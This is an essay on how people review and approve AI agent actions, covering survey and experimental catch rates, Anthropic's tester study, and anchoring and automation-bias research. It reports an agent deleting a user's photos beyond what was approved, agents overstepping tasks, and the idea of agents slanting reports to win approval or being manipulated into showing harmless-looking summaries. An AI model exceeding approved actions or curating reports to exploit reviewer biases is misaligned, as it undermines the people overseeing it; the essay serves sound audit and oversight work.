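# Exploitable cognitive biases in people who approve AI agent actions

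## How people approve agent actions, and when a bias can be exploited

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions to complete a task, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Many agents stop to ask a person, the reviewer, for approval. The reviewer usually decides from a report, which is whatever the agent tells them about an action, a plan or a result.

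Psychologists have catalogued many cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. They matter for agent review because the system that requests approval also writes the report, so it determines which facts the reviewer sees first and which are left out. A curated report is one whose contents, order or wording favour approval, intentionally or not. People who run or audit reviews need to know which biases such a report could exploit and which are harmless in practice.

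Suppose a company tells an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent finds a large folder, calls it "old build files" (the disposable output of compiling software) and asks to delete it. The folder does contain old build files, but it also holds the only copy of last month's customer logs.

### Prompts, plans and finished work

The smallest unit of review is the permission prompt, a request to approve one action before it runs. In the disk-space example, the reviewer would see a delete command, the folder's path and the words "old build files". People differ in how carefully they read such prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About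 a quarter focus on the command or title. A reviewer who reads only the title of the disk-space request sees only the agent's own label.

Some actions never produce a prompt. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that the Claude chatbot, with a tool set to "Needs approval", sometimes let an automated check approve an action without telling the user. Since August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have by default used an automated check instead of prompts on most subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the decisions left to people should be the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

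A reviewer can also approve a plan, which lists the steps the agent intends to take. "Remove old build files" might then be the fourth step of nine, and quite possibly nobody, including the agent, has looked inside the folder yet. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a deployment of HULA, a system that requires engineers to approve a file-by-file plan before coding starts. The engineers approved 82% of the plans. None of these figures measures how carefully people read what they were reviewing.

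People who approve a plan also tend to treat the work that follows as approved. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, and found that several treated the plan as an accurate guide to what the agent did afterwards. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. This saves a lot of reading, but if the plan describes a step too mildly, the developer may never check that step again.

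The last point of review is the finished work, which includes the changed files, test results, the agent's summary and the log (a step-by-step record of what the agent did). Review at this stage can find an irreversible mistake but can't prevent it. In the disk-space case, the summary would show how much space was freed, but the customer logs would already be gone.

An agent's actions may also leave no trace in the product. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agents did. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code were not clearly more careful with actions. Of this group, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

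In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend using an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to determine where to require a human decision. By that rule, the deletion needs its own approval prompt, whatever the reviewer thought of the plan.

### How a report comes to mislead

The most ordinary cause of harmful agent actions is an honest mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test resource. It also lists overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow.

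In a case similar to the disk-space example, venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. By his account, as dev.ua reported it, the agent asked permission to delete temporary Office files, he agreed, and a folder of family photos disappeared. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* puts the loss at roughly 15 years of photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* adds that the deletion bypassed the Trash folder and that Apple's support staff helped to restore the files. In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent explained that a script had deleted the folder by mistake, as if it were a separate, empty one. This account rests entirely on Davidov's posts. If they are accurate, the deletion went beyond what he had approved, and even a reviewer without any known bias would have approved the request.

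Training can slant reports more systematically. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a machine handles, the less its operator practises the skills needed when it fails. Reviewers need to know the task and keep track of what the agent is doing, but using the agent gives them less practice at both. A tired or disengaged reviewer approves quickly and accepts any fluent explanation. If the developer then counts approvals as successes in training, the model learns to produce confident, easily skimmed reports, which make the next reviewer even less attentive. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the approval that developers can measure may differ from the correct, well-scrutinised action they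 want.

Some links in this chain have more support than others. Mitchell and colleagues support the loss of skill and attention with research on automation, developers' own accounts and a brain-recording study of people who wrote essays with a language model. They call the training loop "potential" and present no case in which an agent's reports drifted as its reviewers tired.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan. This shows that the task is harder, but not that people fail to learn it. To the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they reply that reading explanations uses the same attention that is running out, and that explanations can themselves sway the reader. Others hope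 that training on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary. They reply, more persuasively, that such training would learn from the very approvals in question. Much then depends on whether developers check approvals against some independent measure, such as whether data later turned out to be missing from the disk. Without that check, a feedback loop between approvals and training is plausible, but it has not been demonstrated.

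Outsiders are the remaining source. Bengio and colleagues warn of attacks that lead an agent to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

All three causes could put the same description, "old build files", on the reviewer's screen, but they differ in direction. Honest errors can make a harmless folder sound important as easily as they make an important one sound harmless, whereas training for approval and outside manipulation both slant the description towards approval. A defender who plans only for random mistakes will underestimate how often that slant coincides with the reviewer's weakness.

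### What looks like a bias and isn't

If nothing in the prompt or the plan revealed the customer logs, the reviewer who approved the deletion lacked information. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% expressed doubt about the actions that agents claimed to be taking, and one interviewee said of sub-agents' actions that "you can't really perceive" them. Listing the folder's contents helps a reviewer in this position, but training them to think harder does not.

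Low effort can also be sensible. Let *p* be the chance that an action is bad, *d* the chance that a check would reveal it, and *L* the time lost if the action goes through. A check that takes time *c* is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. Suppose one request in a thousand is bad and a check always reveals it. If a bad action would cause two hours of rework, the check saves 7.2 seconds on average, so it isn't worth making if it takes 30 seconds. If the damage would take 200 hours to repair, the same check saves 12 minutes on average.

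Practitioners seem to follow something like this rule, by their own account. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82.2% said they grant permission more readily in an isolated environment. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents were also more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%). Some of these developers may have backups or other protections that make quick approval reasonable, but a survey of self-reported habits can't show whether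 they do.

An auditor can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If adding the missing fact turns the approval into a refusal, the reviewer lacked information. If the auditor raises the stakes and tells the reviewer, and the reviewer then opens the folder, the earlier low effort was probably a choice. If the decision changes when only the order, the wording or the agent's stated verdict changes, a bias is the likely explanation. However, "safe to delete" is real evidence when it comes from an agent that is usually right, so a reviewer who responds to it may not be biased.

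### Counting good and bad decisions

Three numbers describe how a review performs. The catch rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer refuses. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer refuses. Prevalence is the share of all reviewed actions that are bad.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment on approving agent actions. In one arm, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions that an agent proposed during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The day's task required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond it.

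| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions (beyond the task) | 142 | 96 | 238 |
| Acceptable actions (required by the task) | 22 | 352 | 374 |
| All actions | 164 | 448 | 612 |

The catch rate is 142/238, or about 60%. The false alarm rate is 22/374, about 6%, and prevalence is 238/612, about 39%. (Anthropic's figures for its automated check use the false-negative rate, which is one minus the catch rate, and the false-positive rate, which is the false alarm rate.)

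It is debatable how bad the seven bad actions were. One was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed, perhaps because they wanted it. Without that item, the catch rate rises to 68%. The item most like the disk-space request was the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which 12 of the 34 approved. Yan worded the prompts plainly and included no recommendations, so people approved these actions without any slant in the report.

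Bad actions are likely to make up far less than 39% of ordinary work, so a high accuracy score doesn't show that a reviewer catches them. If one action in a hundred is bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time and has a catch rate of zero. In 1,000 actions with that share of bad ones, a reviewer with the rates in the table would refuse about six of the ten bad actions and about 58 of the 990 acceptable ones.

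### When a bias is exploitable

A bias deserves a defender's attention if it passes a test with three parts: replication, control and size.

Replication means the effect is real and independent teams have reproduced it. Later studies have failed to find some well-known psychological effects, and a safeguard against one of those wastes reviewers' time.

Control means that whoever shapes the report also controls what triggers the effect. An agent chooses the label on the folder, the order of the facts and whether to add a verdict, but it can't control how well the reviewer slept. It partly controls the number of prompts, which depends on both how the agent works and the settings.

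Designers can take away some of this control by withholding the agent's account of its actions from the reviewer. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its automated check reads, so that the check assesses "what the agent did, not what the agent said". When Anthropic's engineers put those messages back, together with the output of the agent's tools, the check performed worse on a set of 52 real overeager actions. The set was small and the check was automated, so applying the result to people would require further evidence.

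Size means the effect is large enough to turn a refusal into an approval. Many experiments measure a shift on a rating scale, but a reviewer has to say yes or no. If a reassuring label raises a reviewer's confidence in the deletion from 20% to 30%, and that reviewer approves only above 90%, the decision doesn't change. The useful measure is how far the catch rate for the same bad actions drops when reviewers see a curated report instead of a neutral one. Experiments should also measure the false alarm rate. If both rates fall, the curated report has made reviewers more lenient about everything. If only the catch rate falls, the report has made bad actions harder to tell from good ones.

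The evidence on these points falls into three grades. Direct evidence comes from studies of people who approve or refuse agent actions, such as Yan's experiment and Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers. Near evidence comes from studies of people who take advice from an AI system, such as doctors who read a suggested diagnosis. It includes much of the research on automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output instead of checking for oneself. Distant evidence comes from general psychology research that doesn't involve AI.

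The grade measures how much a study's people and task differ from those in agent approval, not the quality of the study. A large experiment in a different setting can show that an effect exists, but it can hardly show how many refusals of a deletion request would become approvals. Claims about the effect's size therefore need direct evidence or a wide margin of doubt. Surveys such as the one by Wu and colleagues involve the right people and the right task, but they record habits and can't show that a change in the report changed anyone's decision.

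## Measuring how often reviewers catch a bad action

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that people reviewing a coding agent's commands caught a dangerous one 13.6% of the time. A research vendor had hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

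Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by the check and 6 were refused only by the tester. By subtraction, both caught 137 and neither caught 110.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
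| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers caught few of the bad commands that the automated check missed. Adding them to the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to catch too.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group or say whether it timed the swap at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who worked fastest. Fatigue or habituation (a weakening response to a repeated stimulus) could also explain the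 drop.

### How far the 13.6% figure reaches

With this many testers, chance alone would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. The setting raises bigger doubts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted folder and no reason to spend even a few seconds checking. Someone whose customer logs are on the server has more reason to look. But other features of the study should have made the task easier. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a request to delete "old build files" looks routine.

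The figure describes typical testers, and careful reviewers may do much better. Anthropic wrote in its March 2026 account of the automated check that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment in the post announcing that the check would replace prompts by default. Anthropic doesn't list the dangerous commands in the post. It describes the participants there as professional testers but calls them "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, so their experience is unclear. I would be surprised if details like these could explain the 75-percentage-point gap, but they could easily change either number.

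Each tester was observed only once, so the figure also can't show how any individual behaves. About one tester in seven might read every prompt, or every tester might read about one prompt in seven. A company could improve its reviews by choosing its reviewers in the first case, but not in the second. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require testing the same people repeatedly.

Anthropic published no false alarm rate for the testers. For the automated check, it reported that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees in March. Without a false alarm rate, the testers' 13.6% catch rate doesn't show that they could spot danger, since refusing 13.6% of all commands at random would give the same result. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts, so if nearly all prompts are acceptable, their false alarm rate can't be much above 3%. If the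 testers had a similar false alarm rate, they refused dangerous commands more than four times as often as harmless ones, which would mean they had some ability to tell the two apart but rarely used it.

### Studies in which judging was the whole task

Other studies found much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on bad requests. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action refused 45% of the bad requests and 8% of the acceptable ones.

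*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, 2026) covers a much larger set of decisions, 409,000 from over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. It isn't an academic study, and its players had volunteered to look for threats.

| Study | Reviewers | Share of bad actions | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
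|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One swapped prompt per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a timed game | About 34% | About two-thirds | No overall figure |

The studies differed in their participants, actions and screens, so the table can't show why Anthropic's testers did so much worse. They probably did worse partly because prompts interrupted their coding, whereas participants in the other three studies only had to judge requests. Bad requests were also more common in those studies, at one in every two or three decisions, and people may look less carefully for something they rarely see.

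Players of the game missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands. If Anthropic's dangerous commands were about as obvious, most people can recognise such a command when they look for it, and the testers mostly weren't looking. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how obvious the commands were without a list of them.

Reviewers can also achieve a high catch rate by refusing a lot. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players refused 45% of the time when shown a harmless command that clears build output. The request in the disk-space example is nearly the same, except that it also deletes customer logs. A reviewer who refuses to delete "old build files" may not know about the logs and may just dislike deletions, but the refusal would still count as a catch.

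Reviewers have also stopped agents outside experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a software maintainer who refused an agent's harmful code. The institute adds that the margin was narrow in several cases.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March, and takes this to suggest that many of them click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't support that conclusion, because it also depends on how many prompts are dangerous. If one prompt in 500 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous action and nothing else would approve 99.8% of prompts, and users who approve 97% would be refusing some safe actions.

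With prevalence *p*, catch rate *C* and false alarm rate *F*, the share of prompts that a reviewer refuses is

*p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*.

When one prompt in 500 is dangerous, refusals of dangerous actions can't exceed 0.2% of all prompts, so nearly all refusals are of acceptable actions. A reviewer who catches every dangerous action and has a false alarm rate of 2.8% refuses about 3% of prompts, the same share as someone who refuses 3% at random and catches almost no dangerous actions. An auditor who sees only the approval rate can't tell the two apart. Many real refusals probably have nothing to do with danger, because a developer may refuse a harmless command after changing their mind about the task.

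The 97% approval rate also leaves out the prompts that users have switched off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. These figures are better evidence that people find prompts a nuisance than the approval rate is. They don't show that all these users were careless, since someone working in an isolated environment may have judged the risk correctly.

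Anthropic reports that users refuse 3% of single prompts but reject 39% of plans. Users may well scrutinise plans more, as Anthropic infers, but a plan also contains many steps, and an objection to any one of them is enough to reject it. If reviewers objected to each step independently with a probability of 3%, they would reject a 16-step plan 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39) without taking any more care over each step.

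Rejecting a plan can also be milder than refusing a command. No work has started, so users can easily reject a safe plan just to ask for a different approach. Once they have removed the steps they dislike, later prompts should contain less to refuse. The people who ask for plans may also have harder tasks or more cautious habits. The HULA engineers rejected only 18% of plans, so rejection rates evidently vary a lot between systems. To find out whether people review plans more carefully, researchers would have to put the same known mistake in a plan and in a single prompt and compare how often people catch it.

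Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and with the automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded the sessions for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check.

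This comparison at least covers real work and real losses. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the pipeline flags more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the share with serious harm will differ even if the overall risk is the same. The comparison also leaves out harmful actions that people refused, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

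### When people check and still miss the defect

Reviewers of finished work have more time and more to examine than someone answering an approval prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read, run or edit it, or question the agent, before handing it over. In two of the six tasks, the code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

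Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), with one task excluded because it had no usable result. The figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high for misses as for successes, so an auditor would learn very little from asking reviewers how sure they are.

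Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they resolved. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect.

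These participants relied on the automatic checks alone in only 6 of the 71 tasks. In 23, they ran a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Participants misread that evidence in five cases. In the disk-space example, asking the agent whether it is sure about the folder would be a generic check, while searching the folder for anything other than build output would be a specific one and would find the logs.

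Participants resolved 28% of defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. They made extra checks about as often as before, in 91% of tasks, but aimed them better and more often understood what the checks showed. The feedback may have caused the improvement, but every participant received it, so practice could also explain the change.

Each round of the study included one task in which the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after that failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people suspicious and that a single success reassures them again.

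However, the 11 tasks came from only six people, and even if we treat the tasks as independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 41%. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Overall, participants did about equally well before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). The counts also differ by one, since 40% of the 35 later tasks is 14 successes but the two groups contain only 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

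### Tracing a miss to a bias

A tester who approved a dangerous command may have trusted the agent, stopped reading after dozens of harmless prompts, not understood the command, or decided that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Anthropic recorded only the approval, so we can't tell which reason applied. Dissanayake and colleagues came closer to identifying the reason by tracing what people checked, but a generic check could come from trust in the agent, a lack of programming skill, or a wish to finish. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, so some of the misses probably reflect a lack of skill.

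Reviewers miss other bad actions because they lack information. Hossain and colleagues gave another 20 volunteers the exact details of each action, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. This group approved 39 of 120 bad requests, while the group with the ordinary prompt approved 66 of 120. The added information also raised the false alarm rate from 8% to 12.5%, so a little of the improvement may be due to general caution. Most of it probably came from facts that the ordinary prompt left out.

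None of these experiments varied how favourable the agent's account was while keeping the action and the facts the same. They show that people miss many bad actions, but we can't tell from them how many of the misses came from anchoring, automation bias or any other bias.

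## Testing for anchoring on the agent's own verdict

An agent that asks to delete a folder may add a verdict, such as "safe to delete" or "5% risk". A reviewer who reads the verdict first may judge the evidence differently. Psychologists have studied this effect, called anchoring, for over fifty years.

### How anchoring works

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The number was obviously irrelevant, but the median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

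One explanation for anchoring is insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move away from it and stop at the first value that seems plausible. If a reviewer would find any risk between 12% and 40% plausible, starting from the agent's estimate of 5% might lead them to stop at 12%. The other explanation is selective recall. Asking yourself whether the anchor could be right brings to mind facts that fit it, so a reviewer who reads "old build files" may remember earlier clean-ups and forget that another program saves its logs in the same place.

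Different explanations of anchoring suggest different defences. If people stop adjusting too soon, more effort should help. If they recall only facts that fit the anchor, they need contrary facts, which they might find by deliberately considering the opposite. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, the results fitted adjustment better than selective recall, but they also fitted an account based on noise in people's estimates. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) write in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* that no theory of anchoring is generally accepted, so a defence shouldn't depend on a single theory.

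Researchers measure anchoring in two ways. The anchoring index compares groups who saw different anchors:

anchoring index = (high-anchor estimate − low-anchor estimate) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the anchoring index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors.

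The weight of advice follows one person who makes an estimate, sees some advice and then estimates again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0, and someone who adopts it completely gives it a weight of 1. An auditor can calculate this weight only if the reviewer recorded an estimate before seeing the agent's.

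### How well anchoring replicates

Anchoring has replicated better than most effects in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff et al., 2014), the report of the Many Labs project, describes attempts to replicate 13 effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total. Four of the questions tested anchoring, on subjects such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations (*d*), compared with 0.93 in the original study, and all four differences were statistically significant in every sample. Two other effects, from showing people a flag or a picture of money, did not replicate.

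The Many Labs figures may overstate the bias. The original experiment asked people to compare the quantity with the anchor before estimating it. Klein and colleagues left out that comparison and gave people the anchoring information directly, so some participants may have reasonably taken it as a hint.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports that judgments made after high and low anchors differ by an average of 0.825 standard deviations. The average stays large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. But about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular setting.

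Röseler and colleagues collected the raw data from 96 studies, with 21,359 people and 88,914 estimates. They found no difference in anchoring between published and unpublished studies, or between studies that had registered their plans in advance and those that hadn't. If selective publication alone had produced the effect, it would have looked weaker in the unpublished data.

The results are much weaker for incidental anchors, which are numbers that happen to be nearby. An earlier experiment had suggested that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks and colleagues, 2020) found no significant effect of this kind in three studies, although ordinary anchors worked well. *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, also lists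 a failed replication in Many Labs 2, the follow-up to Many Labs, where the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original.

When guarding against anchoring, a defender can therefore ignore stray numbers in a report, such as the folder's size or the date in its name, and focus on estimates of what the reviewer is judging, such as a stated risk of data loss.

### Judges and other professionals

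Professional experience doesn't remove anchoring. In a 2006 experiment, Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 gave about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 gave about five. In an older study, estate agents' valuations of a house followed its listing price.

A meta-analysis summarised by Palo Alto University covers 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. The anchoring effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group that saw no anchor and 0.91 in studies without one. Studies without a control group can only compare a high anchor with a low one, so their result combines the effects of both. The smaller figure is therefore the better guide to how much a single verdict from an agent might shift an approver's judgment.

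These studies have several weaknesses. The meta-analysis includes some evidence of publication bias, and its results suggest that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor may change the effect. Sentencing a fictional defendant also has no consequences. Many legal anchors, unlike dice, are informative. A prosecutor's demand reflects some knowledge of the case and of usual sentences, so a judge who moves towards it isn't necessarily making a mistake. An agent's verdict is more like the prosecutor's demand than the dice.

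Anchoring also looks weaker in some practical decisions than its reputation suggests. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell something. Early studies found strong effects, but later studies found weaker and less consistent effects.

### Pathologists with an AI estimate on screen

The closest numerical evidence on AI advice comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then two weeks later judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

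In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. A second measure, a version of the weight of advice limited to between 0 and 1, averaged 0.51 and rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown. For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards other people's advice, and a study in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate of cancer risk.

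These weights may overstate how much the AI influenced anyone. An expert who ignores the AI completely in the second round will still tend to give an estimate similar to the AI's, because both describe the same tissue. If the AI's estimate and the expert's first estimate are about equally accurate, the model could give each a weight near one half even if the AI had no influence. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that such weights are hard to interpret when adviser and judge see the same information. A group that judged the images twice without the AI would have helped to settle this, but the study didn't include one.

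The advice probably still influenced the experts. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, as expected if they used the advice, though practice may have helped. They also seemed to use it selectively. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when that estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first one, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this gap is probably an artefact, since an expert whose first estimate was badly wrong will tend to do better the second time even without advice.

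It isn't clear that haste generally strengthens anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that anchoring was stronger when people had to keep something else in mind, but Röseler (2024) reports three replications with 657 people in which such a mental load made no difference.

Rosbach and colleagues also checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of 560 cases, the expert's second estimate had crossed the line to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected an error and 38 introduced one. So the average estimate improved, but the switches did no good overall at the threshold. (The gap between 29 and 38 could easily be chance.)

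The 38 new errors are 7% of all cases, which the study reports as its main rate of automation bias. That percentage is hard to apply to other settings because it includes cases where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The rate among cases where the AI was wrong must be higher. But an expert whose first estimate was 24% might write 27% two weeks later without an AI's help, so some of the 38 errors may be ordinary inconsistency.

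### When wrong advice replaces "I don't know"

Randomised experiments give better evidence that AI advice causes a change. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people online about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers selected questions that their language model almost always got wrong and randomly chose which participants had access to its answers.

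| Experiment | People | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people had to ask for the AI's answer. In experiment 4, the answer appeared automatically, as an agent's verdict does in a permission prompt, and the effect was about as large.

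Without money at stake, people with access to the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

Where money was at stake, a correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one lost ten cents and declining cost nothing. Declining therefore made sense whenever the chance of being right was below one half. Based on the published rates, people with the AI in experiment 2 lost about six cents per question, and people without it lost about one. The payments made people more careful. They asked for the AI's answer 4.9 times out of six, compared with 5.4 without them, and were right more often, but they still rarely declined.

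Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that. People whose chatbot usually answers trivia correctly have reason to believe its answer to another trivia question. The experiments show that wrong advice can remove people's hesitation and cost them money, which is worrying for reviewers, but they don't show that it was unreasonable to believe the advice. It also remains untested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right.

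In agent review, the equivalent of answering "I don't know" is holding a request until someone has looked in the folder. If an agent's verdict affects reviewers in the same way, a reviewer who would have asked what else the folder contains may approve the deletion instead. This is an extrapolation from film trivia, but it matters because holding the request would have saved the customer logs.

### Anchoring, automation bias and sensible trust

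A reviewer who follows the agent's verdict may be anchored, may have failed to check, or may be rightly relying on good advice. Automation bias, which covers the failure to check, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person accepts a wrong recommendation, such as "safe to delete". In an error of omission, they miss a problem, such as logs in the folder to be deleted, because the system didn't flag it.

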